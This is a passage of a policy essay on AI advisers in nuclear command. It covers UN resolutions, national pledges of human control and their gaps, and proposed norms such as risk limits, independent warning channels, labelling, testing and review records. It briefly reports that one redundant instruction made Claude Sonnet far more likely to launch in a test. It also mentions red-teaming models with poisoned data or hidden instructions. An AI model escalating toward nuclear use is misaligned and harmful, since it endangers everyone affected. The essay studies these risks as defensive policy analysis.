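Nuclear-armed states have resisted outside rules on their nuclear forces for decades. In 2025 the United Nations First Committee approved a draft resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9. France, Israel, North Korea and Russia were among those voting against, according to the UN record. In late 2026 all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the first review conference of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, where 75 states called for human control of these weapons, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

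This resistance does not at first seem to explain the focus on battlefield weapons, because the same governments also resist rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against the October 2026 resolution. According to the AFP report, countries with autonomous weapons are as reluctant to accept limits as countries with nuclear weapons. But meetings on autonomous weapons have continued for 12 years despite their opposition.

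France's record is better evidence that nuclear matters meet a different kind of resistance. In September 2025 France was one of 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. Later that year it co-sponsored a General Assembly resolution on military AI in general. It then opposed the draft on nuclear command. France may have objected to the wording of that draft rather than the subject, and one country's votes can't explain what the others did. But France's record shows that a government can support rules on AI weapons and still want to keep its nuclear command out of UN resolutions.

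Russia and the United States attend the Geneva talks, where the consensus rule gives each of them a veto, but stay away from the ban treaty, where they would have none. The veto may explain the difference, because a state that has one can discuss a subject for years without having to accept a rule it opposes. This is an inference from how the forums work, and neither government has described its choice in these terms.

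### The arrival of language models

Diplomats may have paid little attention to AI advisers in the past because capable language models are recent. When the Geneva talks began in 2014, no software could write a plausible intelligence assessment. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the broader debate on military AI began the following year.

The timing is consistent with this explanation, though Bruun and colleagues don't attribute the change to language models. The explanation also accounts for only part of the neglect. Computers were processing missile warnings long before 2014. Payne wrote about AI advisers in 2018, and SIPRI published a study of AI and nuclear risk in 2020. Researchers had seen the problem, but no UN body was responsible for dealing with it.

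### How human control moved into the nuclear debate

The weapons campaign demands that a human stay in control of the use of force. In strategic AI a human already decides, so people who see human control as the remedy may conclude that nothing needs fixing. American officers who want AI in nuclear command routinely add that a human will stay in the loop. In his 2025 report, Guterres urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use.

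The belief that a human decision removes the danger may have kept AI advice off the agenda, though this is an inference. Not everyone seems to share that belief. Many contributors to the same report warned that miscalculation, unintended escalation and other risks are particularly serious when AI supports decisions to use force.

In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the artificial intelligence–nuclear nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find that talks on battlefield weapons shaped the nuclear debate over human control. Those talks emphasise accountability, judgement and the ability to intervene. But governments interpret these ideas very differently, and applying them to nuclear systems remains contentious.

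The weapons experts had at least begun to work out what control involves. Some states argued that the law requires "meaningful human control", while others said the human involvement needed depends on the circumstances. In 2025 most states supported the chair's compromise wording, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". They liked including both "control" and "judgment" because the two serve different purposes.

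There was still a dispute over whether humanitarian law already implies this requirement. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that it does, while the United States replied that control and judgement are useful guidance but not existing legal duties. India and Israel also had reservations, including about whether people would have to exercise control during a weapon's design and deployment as well as its use.

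Human control is defined much more vaguely for nuclear decisions than for battlefield weapons. Su and colleagues find broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight. One government may mean a human "in the loop", who must approve an action, while another may accept a human "on the loop", who supervises a system and can stop it. Governments also define nuclear command, control and communications differently. In China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, whereas the American definition is much broader.

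The main thing missing from the nuclear debate is attention to the separate steps that lead to an attack. In the talks on battlefield weapons, delegates treat identifying, selecting and engaging a target as distinct functions, and can ask what a person does in each. Nuclear commitments centre on the decision to use a weapon, so a state could automate launch detection, the judgement about who fired and the ranking of responses, and still truthfully say that a human decides.

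A commander's control over an autonomous weapon is inadequate if the commander can't use the weapon in line with humanitarian law, but a promise that a human will decide on nuclear use includes no similar legal test of how much that person must understand. Of the parts of human control, accountability carries over best to nuclear decisions, since a president would plainly answer for a launch. Judgement and the ability to intervene depend on time and reliable information, which the promise doesn't provide.

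### The wider debate since 2023

Rule-makers now focus less narrowly on weapons than they once did. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea convened the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The ICRC cited the summit that year as a sign that governments wanted to act. In November the United States issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an initiative outside the UN. A second REAIM summit followed in September 2024, and the organisers postponed the third from September 2025 to February 2026.

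An independent commission set up by the first summit kept the process going during the delay. South Korea launched the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, at a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025. The debate was the Council's third formal meeting on AI and security in three years, and South Korea did not intend it to produce any decisions.

The General Assembly moved towards its own process. In resolution 79/239, from December 2024, it asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. A year later, it adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi and the United States voted against it, although the United States had led the Political Declaration only two years earlier. The resolution scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026, whereas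 the weapons experts had met for ten days in 2025 alone.

The Secretary-General's report covers decision support. The states that replied saw benefits in using AI for strategic analysis, threat detection and intelligence that supports decisions, but they also worried about miscalculation and unintended escalation. Those concerns apply directly to strategic AI, though the report discusses them for military AI in general.

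When the replies discuss specific problems, however, they mostly focus on the battlefield. One of the main challenges was that AI shortens the time for targeting decisions. States named 11 priorities for future talks, and the one closest to strategic AI covers systems that "directly support combat operations". That description fits target-recommendation software such as Lavender much better than a briefing on whether to go to war. Another priority is compliance with international law, "in particular international humanitarian law", which emphasises conduct in war over the decision to start one. The phrase "use of force" obscures this difference because it can mean a single air strike or a whole war.

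The UN's division between military and civilian AI could create another gap. In 2025 the Assembly also established a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but limited both to non-military uses. If a government used a commercial language model to draft briefings in a nuclear crisis, the panel and the dialogue couldn't examine this because the use is military, and the weapons experts couldn't because the model is not a weapon. States could discuss it only in the informal exchanges on military AI, where they have no mandate to draft rules.

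## What do existing commitments cover, and what do they leave out?

No international commitment stops a government from using AI to advise its leader on nuclear weapons. Most official promises concern the decision itself, which a human still makes when an AI only advises. The main exception dates from 2022, when the United States, Britain and France also promised human involvement in "informing" the decision. None of these promises is a treaty obligation, and the nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what any of them requires in practice.

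### Informing, deciding and executing

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that governments affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects the official statements made since then.

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France went further than the commission in a joint paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. Informing covers everything that shapes what a leader knows and can choose from, and executing covers everything that turns the leader's choice into a launch. The three countries did not specify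 who decides, but the word "sovereign" implies that a government does.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement was the first on this subject to include both China and the United States, but it does not cover the use of AI to inform that decision or to carry it out.

In section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. This principle requires someone to physically act before a weapon is launched, but it doesn't cover how the president reached the decision.

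### One warning under three texts

Suppose an intelligence agency's language model summarises reports on a rival's missile forces. A week later, a classifier reports that the rival has launched missiles. A planning program then gives the president three ways to strike back and leaves out the option of waiting for radar confirmation. The president picks one, and another program sends the order to the missile crews. The table shows which of these programs each commitment covers, on a plain reading, if nobody reviews the software's output at any step. For comparison, it also includes a program that replaces the president.

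| Software working without human review | US, British and French formula (2022) | China–US statement (2024) | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model summarises intelligence a week earlier | Unclear | No | No |
| Classifier reports an attack | Yes | No | No |
| Planning program selects the president's options | Yes | No | No |
| Program chooses a response in the president's place | By implication | Yes | By implication |
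| Program sends the order and launches the missiles | Yes | No | Yes |

The China–US promise would let a government automate the first three steps. The 2022 formula would at least require people to be involved in the warning and in preparing options.

It is unclear whether the 2022 formula covers the summary in the first row, because the formula applies only to "critical" actions. The summary was one of many routine documents when the language model wrote it, so nobody had reason to think it critical. It became critical a week later, when it made the president more inclined to believe the alarm.

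### What counts as involvement

The 2022 formula also does not specify how much a person has to do. An officer who reads an AI-written summary and forwards it without opening the reports behind it is involved, but it is less clear that the officer is in control.

American officials often describe the requirement as a human "in the loop", a phrase borrowed from weapons policy. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, applies to systems that need a human operator to select targets and authorise attacks on them. That definition suits a missile battery, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a human is in the loop when software informs a president, because a briefing involves no target to select or attack to authorise.

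The American wording has also changed. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In May 2026, the Trump administration promised one "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions, but dropped the reference to critical actions. The newer version is stricter because officials can't exempt a system by calling it non-critical. It could also be looser, because one person somewhere in the process might be enough, whereas the older version required human involvement in every critical action. The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 wording as a reaffirmation of the same policy, as its drafters probably intended.

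Both American versions cover decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it. The addition is useful because a president might rely on software to judge whether an enemy had stopped firing.

As of July 2026, the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Have seven of the nine pledged human control?

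Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged human control, if any official statement of support counts as a pledge. Their commitments differ, and the factsheet has no entry for the other two states, Israel and North Korea.

| State | Main wording | Does it cover advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop for informing and executing decisions (2026) | Yes |
| Britain | The 2022 joint formula, and "human political control" at all times | Yes |
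| France | The 2022 joint formula, which its 2026 report to the NPT conference recalled | Yes |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 summit text that repeats the joint formula | Yes, but only through that endorsement |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" (2026) | Unclear |
| China | Human control over the decision (2024), and over weapons systems (2025) | Not clearly |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons remain under human control (2026) | Not clearly |
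| Israel and North Korea | None listed | No |

Only three states have made the broader promise in their own documents. Pakistan is a fourth if we count its endorsement of the text from the second REAIM summit on military AI. In a submission to the United Nations, Pakistan noted that some states had committed to meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use, said it supported the principle and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. The submission supports a rule but gives little information about how Pakistan runs its own forces.

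Russia's statement is the hardest to interpret. It covers "the field of nuclear weapons", which is broad enough to include early warning, but a human could play the decisive role simply by giving the final order. In December 2024, Russia had objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some merit, but "decisive role" is no better defined.

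India's wording varied during 2026. In February its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control. That phrase could also cover decisions about alert levels or moving warheads. On 19 October the member of parliament Manish Tewari told the United Nations that humans should take "the decision to use nuclear weapons", as News India Times (2026) reported. The narrower October wording may not signal a change of policy, but it is close to the wording of the China–US statement.

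### Resolution 80/23

*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, describes the danger more broadly than any other text so far, though its demands are not the broadest. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed it, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025. Its preamble lists distorted decision-making, less time to respond, automation bias, hallucinations and misleading outputs. These are mostly problems with advice, and no pledge by a nuclear-armed state describes them in such detail.

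The operative paragraphs, which contain what the Assembly wants states to do, are less specific. In them the Assembly:

- demands that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI
- urges nuclear-weapon states that haven't yet done so to publish policies affirming this control, and to put it into practice
- stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures
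- puts the subject on the agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026

The published policies should also affirm that AI systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly asks governments to tell other states how they implement these measures, but only voluntarily and as far as national security allows.

The resolution's demand applies to systems, whereas most pledges apply to decisions. The demand therefore covers advice from a classifier or planning program inside nuclear command, even if a human makes every decision. It does not cover the intelligence agency's language model in the earlier example, because that model is outside the command system. Control over a system is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Officers who can switch off a warning program have some control over it, but they may still be unable to tell whether its latest warning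 is true.

The phrase about initiating decisions is also ambiguous. An automatic alarm arguably initiates a decision, because it starts the process that ends with a president choosing whether to retaliate. The more natural reading is that software must not order a launch by itself, which an advisory system never does.

It is also unclear which governments the Assembly asked to publish policies. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon State" means only the five recognised nuclear powers. If the Assembly used the term in that sense, its request doesn't cover India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The demand for human control is not limited to those five powers.

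### The vote and the reasons for it

The Assembly's First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The full Assembly later adopted it by 118 to 9, also with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained.

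A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises the reasons they gave. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. France, Britain and the United States could not support a text that ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. China abstained for similar reasons. Pakistan thought the resolution left out risks beyond nuclear command systems and overlooked differences in how states run those systems and how much they disclose.

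The Western objection describes the text accurately. The resolution mentions benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but not faster warning or more options for a leader. But it doesn't prohibit AI in nuclear command, and its central demand is close to what the three governments had already promised. The preamble quotes the 2022 formula, though it attributes it only to France and Britain. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-weapon states were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. This is plausible because a government can reinterpret or drop its own pledge more easily than one that 118 states have endorsed.

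The United States gave a broader reason for opposing the companion resolution on military AI in general. Klare reports that its delegation feared a global regime that would impose "centralized control" over a critical technology. The same fear may have influenced its vote on the nuclear resolution, though the explanation did not address that text.

Russia's condition could put off the subject indefinitely, since the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states eight months later. Pakistan's criticism is the most relevant to strategic AI, because a resolution limited to nuclear command systems will leave out much of the software that shapes a leader's view of a crisis.

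### How human control fell out of the NPT draft

The 2026 NPT review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, was a chance to agree on common wording because all five recognised nuclear-weapon states took part and the result would have needed their consent. The first draft of its final document referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and included measures against risks from emerging technologies, including interference in command and control. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft had dropped both, leaving a more general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

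Tariq Rauf, who circulated a comparison of the late drafts to diplomats, holds Russia mainly responsible for the deletion of the language on AI in nuclear command. In *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), he writes that Russia alone had opposed that language in earlier drafts and had insisted on wording too hedged to mean anything. The United Nations account confirms the deletion but doesn't identify who wanted it. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that Russian objections apparently led to the removal of two other paragraphs in the final round, on North Korea and on a Ukrainian nuclear plant. They also describe the five nuclear powers, not just Russia, working together to remove specific commitments from the draft.

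The conference ended without an agreed document, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. AI was not the cause, and even an agreed document would have contained no promise of human control. The American delegate said his government had been prepared to accept the last draft, although it had promised a human in the loop in its own report to the conference. Russia claimed a decisive role for human judgement in its report.

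These governments were evidently more willing to describe their own policies than to accept a shared text. A shared text would have let other treaty parties ask at later meetings whether each government was complying. The next review conference is in 2031.

### The Prohibition Treaty conference

The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons agreed on clearer wording on 4 December 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that they warned about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control.

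The declaration explicitly names early warning. The General Assembly's resolution leaves its coverage of early warning in doubt, because some definitions of nuclear command include warning sensors and others might not. However, the declaration comes from states that have no nuclear command systems, and none of the nine governments that have them took part.

The supporters and opponents of these texts may disagree less than the votes suggest. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, warned at a forum shortly before the conference that fast AI could leave less time for deliberation and de-escalation. Governments would have to interpret the behaviour of complex software as well as the intentions of other states. He also acknowledged that AI could improve awareness of a situation and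 identify threats more accurately. France, Britain and the United States had wanted resolution 80/23, which Mexico co-sponsored, to recognise much the same benefits. A future version of the resolution could mention them without weakening the demand for human control, though Russia's objection would remain.

### Trump, Xi and the AI dialogue

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* listed the shared risks as hacking, biological weapons, out-of-control AI agents, military use and mass surveillance. Nuclear command was not listed separately, although "military use" could include it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models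 and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described their agreement to CNBC the next day. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term "SI", for superintelligence. He also said the technology should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Chinese version was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

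Bessent's wording covers more decisions than the 2024 statement, because "any military decisions" includes conventional war. But it requires less of the human, who only has to be involved, and every system that advises a human meets that condition. His account also comes from an interview, which is weaker evidence of a commitment than a text both governments have signed.

The leaders did discuss nuclear weapons, but Bessent described that as a separate conversation about containing the growth of arsenals. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless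 peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists points on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, but none on AI.

In public, the US and Chinese governments have discussed military AI and nuclear weapons only as separate subjects. Experts outside government, meeting in a US–China dialogue that helps inform official talks, have urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) explains that such an incident could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

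The new channel might help in that situation, depending on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The investor Stephen Wu raised both questions in comments quoted by The Straits Times. If an incident means an AI agent breaking into a foreign network, the channel would cover the experts' scenario. It might not cover an early warning classifier that mistakes a rocket for a missile, because the AI error occurs within one country's own systems. The government using the classifier might also think it was under attack and not know that it had an AI incident.

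### American law and the suppliers' terms

The American commitment to human involvement is less secure for advice than for launching weapons. The requirement for human action in execution is in law, under section 1638, so a president can't simply delete it. The promise of a human in the loop for informing decisions comes from executive documents, which a later administration can rewrite. Section 1638 is itself fairly mild, because it sets out what AI "should not" compromise but doesn't prohibit any particular kind of system.

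The companies that supply the models can also set limits. In 2026 Anthropic drew two red lines for the Pentagon's use of its models, against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Neither covers summarising intelligence on a rival's missile forces for the president. OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon have similar limits, plus one on automated high-stakes decisions. That last limit comes closest to covering nuclear advice, but it applies to models that make decisions rather than recommend them.

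A supplier would have trouble enforcing a limit on advice even if it wanted one. A request to summarise 200 intelligence reports looks the same whether the summary goes to an archive or to a president, and on a classified network the supplier may not see the request. A ban on autonomous weapons is easier to enforce, because someone has to connect the model to a weapon.

### From automatic launch to advice on war

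Existing commitments cover automatic launch best. Any of the seven states that let software choose to use nuclear weapons without any human decision would contradict its own public statements. Israel and North Korea have made no comparable promise, and both voted against resolution 80/23.

Existing commitments are ambiguous about warning and planning software. The 2022 formula covers it for the United States, Britain and France, and the resolution covers it wherever it forms part of nuclear command. But a government could claim to comply with both by having an officer approve each output, and outsiders could not check the claim.

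The existing commitments largely leave out software outside nuclear command and advice about conventional war. Suppose a language model recommends a conventional air strike on a nuclear-armed rival's early warning radars. The rival might see the strike as the start of a nuclear attack, so this could be the most dangerous advice a leader receives in the crisis. But the strike uses no nuclear weapon, so the nuclear pledges don't apply. Only the commitment Bessent described is broad enough to cover the strike, and the leader would satisfy it just by giving the order.

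## What norms would strategic AI need?

Arms control has mostly limited things that rivals can count, such as missiles, silos and bombers. Software that advises leaders is much harder to limit. Governments keep it secret, and staff may use the same model for press releases and crisis briefings. An engineer can change its advice by editing one sentence of its instructions, so inspectors might learn little about how it will behave even a few days later.

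Nobody has yet written a complete set of rules for strategic AI. The partners in the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project, who include the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, call earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot". They plan to propose a range of specific policies, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask experts whether they would suit other nuclear-armed states.

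### A limit on accidents

Most official pledges concern what a human must do. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose limiting the risk of an accidental launch instead, whatever mix of people and software a state uses. They borrow the idea from the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators once prescribed particular safety features without calculating how likely each accident was. After a major study of reactor risks in 1975 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they moved towards setting required results and letting operators choose how to achieve them. By 1986 they had a benchmark that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be less than one in a million per year of a reactor's operation.

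For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest that states first agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. States could then set a numerical limit, such as a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts from a fault and follows each way it could get past the safeguards. In Saltini and Pan's example, the fault is a hallucinated threat. Other systems may correct it, or officers may catch it by checking the source data. If both safeguards fail, the false threat becomes the basis for a strike recommendation.

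Suppose a model invents a threat once a year. Other systems fail to correct it 1 time in 1,000, officers then miss it 1 time in 100, and a president who receives it orders a launch 1 time in 100:

1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million a year

That design just meets the limit, but officers who see several systems agree may stop looking for errors. If they miss half of the errors that reach them, the risk rises 50-fold, to 1 in 200,000 a year.

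These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no failures in *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that officers miss fewer than 1 in 100 errors would therefore take about 300 trials without a miss. An armed force could run that many trials with its officers, but nobody can run 300 realistic trials with a president who believes that missiles are on the way.

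Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these techniques deal poorly with human and organisational failures. They also accept that states may be unable to calculate the risk, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They still think the attempt is worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

The method looks more useful for comparing designs than for certifying one. An event tree can show that a separate radar check reduces risk more than another officer reading the same screen, even if the exact figures are guesses. The risk figure would be a weak international commitment because each government would calculate its own. The method also suits false alarms better than slow crises, because a war that a leader starts deliberately after misjudging a rival's intentions isn't an accidental launch.

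### Uses to rule out

In her 2023 study of the five recognised nuclear powers, Saltini recommended a moratorium on large language models and similar general-purpose models in the riskiest parts of NC3. On her scale of impact, monitoring equipment and training crews are low, analysing sensor data is moderate, and suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying targets and spotting launch preparations are high. Only autonomous retaliation ranks higher. She also ties a system's overall risk to how opaque and error-prone the model is and how much it does without supervision.

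The moratorium would last until the models were entirely interpretable and developers had resolved the models' technological risks. Those conditions are so demanding that the proposal is closer to a permanent ban than a pause. The moratorium would also cover only NC3, so it would not apply to language models in intelligence agencies.

Saltini's later work puts less weight on excluding a type of model. With Pan, she argued that such exclusions don't adapt to new technology and don't guarantee a low risk of accidents. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, urges the European Union to fund research to identify high-risk uses, inside NC3 and in the systems around it. Governments could then set thresholds on the principle that no AI failure may lead to catastrophe. The two approaches are more compatible than her criticism suggests.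 If nobody can yet calculate whether a use is safe enough, governments have good reason to prohibit the most dangerous uses in the meantime.

Another option is to restrict what people do with an AI's output. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* collects recommendations from a research project funded by the Australian government. One contributor, the international relations scholar Benjamin Zala, would limit what states use AI-assisted warning data for, giving priority to tasks such as calculating evasive manoeuvres during an attack. A false alarm would then waste some fuel and cause some disruption, but it would not become a reason to retaliate.

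This suggests a fairly narrow prohibition for strategic AI. During a missile warning, officers would not treat a language model's output as evidence of an attack, and no model would rank nuclear responses. A tested classifier could still flag a heat source, and staff could use a language model in peacetime to look for ways out of a crisis. The prohibition would cover the uses with the least evidence behind them and the least time to catch a mistake.

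Some proposals would restrict attacks instead of advice. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which draws on talks among experts from the five recognised nuclear powers, includes a prohibition on offensive AI capacities. Participants in the *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, organised by Pugwash, a network of scientists that works on disarmament, considered agreements not to attack nuclear command systems. Such an agreement could give leaders less reason to interpret a failed sensor as the start of a war, though it wouldn't make advice more accurate.

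### Evidence that does not pass through the AI

For confirmation to be independent, at least one source must reach officers without passing through the AI that interprets the other. Experts in Saltini's tabletop exercises stressed the value of separate warning systems that don't all rely on the same AI data. Many also preferred traditional systems to AI for data analysis. This was a small group in an exercise, so their views don't show what a real crew would do, but they suggest people would use a separate channel if they had one.

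The second channel also has to be readable. An officer can interpret a radar track on a map, but would need more software to make sense of a stream of raw measurements. People also have to keep the skills to read it. A government that kept its old radar displays but dismissed everyone who could read them would technically comply with this norm but get no protection from it. In a brief for Erskine's report, Renic argues that a system optimised for normal conditions becomes brittle when conditions change, as supply chains did during the Covid-19 pandemic. He recommends keeping some "slack", meaning spare capacity that looks inefficient until it is needed.

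Pugwash's list of possible measures includes "visible and manageable failure modes". A blank screen, for example, is safer than a normal-looking display whose data stopped updating ten minutes ago. Su and colleagues suggest a shutdown mechanism, modelled on a commitment that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. But turning off an adviser during a crisis is safe only if officers can continue without it, which requires a separate channel.

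### Telling leaders what a machine wrote

Erskine wants to stop leaders from treating an AI system as if it shares their responsibility, or its output as certain. She recommends that designers avoid human-like features and add reminders of the system's limits, and that leaders be taught that its outputs are guesses based on data. She also proposes "supplementary responsibilities of restraint", which would extend the existing rules on starting a war with duties about whether, when and how to use AI.

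A label on each machine-written passage would be more useful than a general warning on every page, which people soon stop reading. The label would need to name the model and version, list the reports the model used and left out, and show whether a repeated run gave a different answer. It would also have to stay with the passage when someone copied the text into another document. Such labels would be well suited to advice from outside nuclear command, because they would follow the text from office to office.

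Reporting the system's confidence is a harder problem. Nobody could check a figure such as "80% confident" about a nuclear attack, so it would be more honest to state the evidence for the claim, such as two reports from the same source, both more than six hours old.

Suppliers would have to provide some of this information. The law professor Ashley Deeks, another contributor to Erskine's report, recommends contracts that let a defence ministry see a system's data, training process and limitations. Sarah Logan of the Australian National University warns that intelligence agencies cannot easily examine data they buy from commercial vendors. But a leader looking for a reason to attack could ignore even a complete label. In Saltini's exercises, leaders were more likely to trust advice that matched what they already believed.

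### Testing before use and after every change

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to expand AI in NC3. The federation's memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* outlines such a process for the United States. Testers would measure how often a model invents information, using data close to what it would handle in service, some of which might be secret. They would watch operators use the model while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack it, for example with poisoned data or hidden instructions, to see how the software and its users respond.

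The memo assigns five US bodies to write the framework, including Strategic Command and the agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. The AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal's modernisation, or one of its subcommittees. These bodies have the expertise, but Strategic Command would help judge tools that its own commanders have asked for. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, engineers who contributed to Erskine's report, suggest an independent regulator, perhaps modelled on those for other hazardous technologies. They also want each risk assessment to list the events that would require a new one.

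An update should be one of those events. Pugwash lists restrictions on silent software updates as a possible measure. Even a small edit can matter, since Touchent found that one redundant instruction made Claude Sonnet far more likely to launch. A rule that covered only new models would have missed that change. Urgent security fixes are an awkward exception because engineers can't leave a known weakness in place for the months a full test takes. They could install the fix after a shorter test and keep the previous version ready.

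Testing one system at a time would also not reveal the danger of two systems reacting to each other. Deeks recommends that close allies test their systems together in both cooperative and adversarial roles. The same tests could use a model of a rival's software, though the model would probably involve a lot of guesswork.

### Time to deliberate

In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, Nikita Gryazin argues for deliberately building time back into nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends moving away from plans that call for prompt retaliation. States can also take weapons off alert, so that crews need hours or days to prepare them for launch.

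A fixed minimum time for deliberation can't apply to every decision. A president can't deliberate for an hour about missiles that will land in 30 minutes unless the government is prepared to absorb the attack before responding. With so little time, the norm could only require that the president get any time the software saves, and that waiting for more evidence always be one of the options. For a decision to start a war, a government could require a day between an AI-assisted recommendation and the order to attack.

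The time rule would need an exception for a state already under attack, and a false warning would trigger that exception. The rule therefore protects best against a hasty decision to attack first, and it relies on the evidence rule to keep false alarms from triggering the exception.

Experiments could help set the minimum time for a decision. Renic proposes virtual reality exercises that speed up or slow down a decision to find when people can no longer reason about it or override the system. A government might find that ten more minutes make a large difference only in some kinds of crisis.

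### Records for later review

Saltini's exercises suggested that leaders can often judge an AI-enhanced system's reliability only after a crisis, and without records they may not be able to judge it even then. A useful record would contain the model's version, the data and instructions it received, every answer it gave, and what people did with each answer. It would show whether an officer had asked the same question eight times and passed on only the last answer.

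Deeks recommends open reviews of AI errors in the field, with reviews of civilian casualties as a possible model. The Arms Control Association wants independent audits and regular reports from military officials on their use of AI tools in nuclear operations. Reports of near misses would be especially valuable because they are the closest thing to data on catastrophic failures. But officials who expect blame have a reason to discuss a doubtful warning by phone and leave it out of the written record. Reviewers would probably learn more if they excused honest mistakes but punished officials for missing records.

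### Exchanges between rivals

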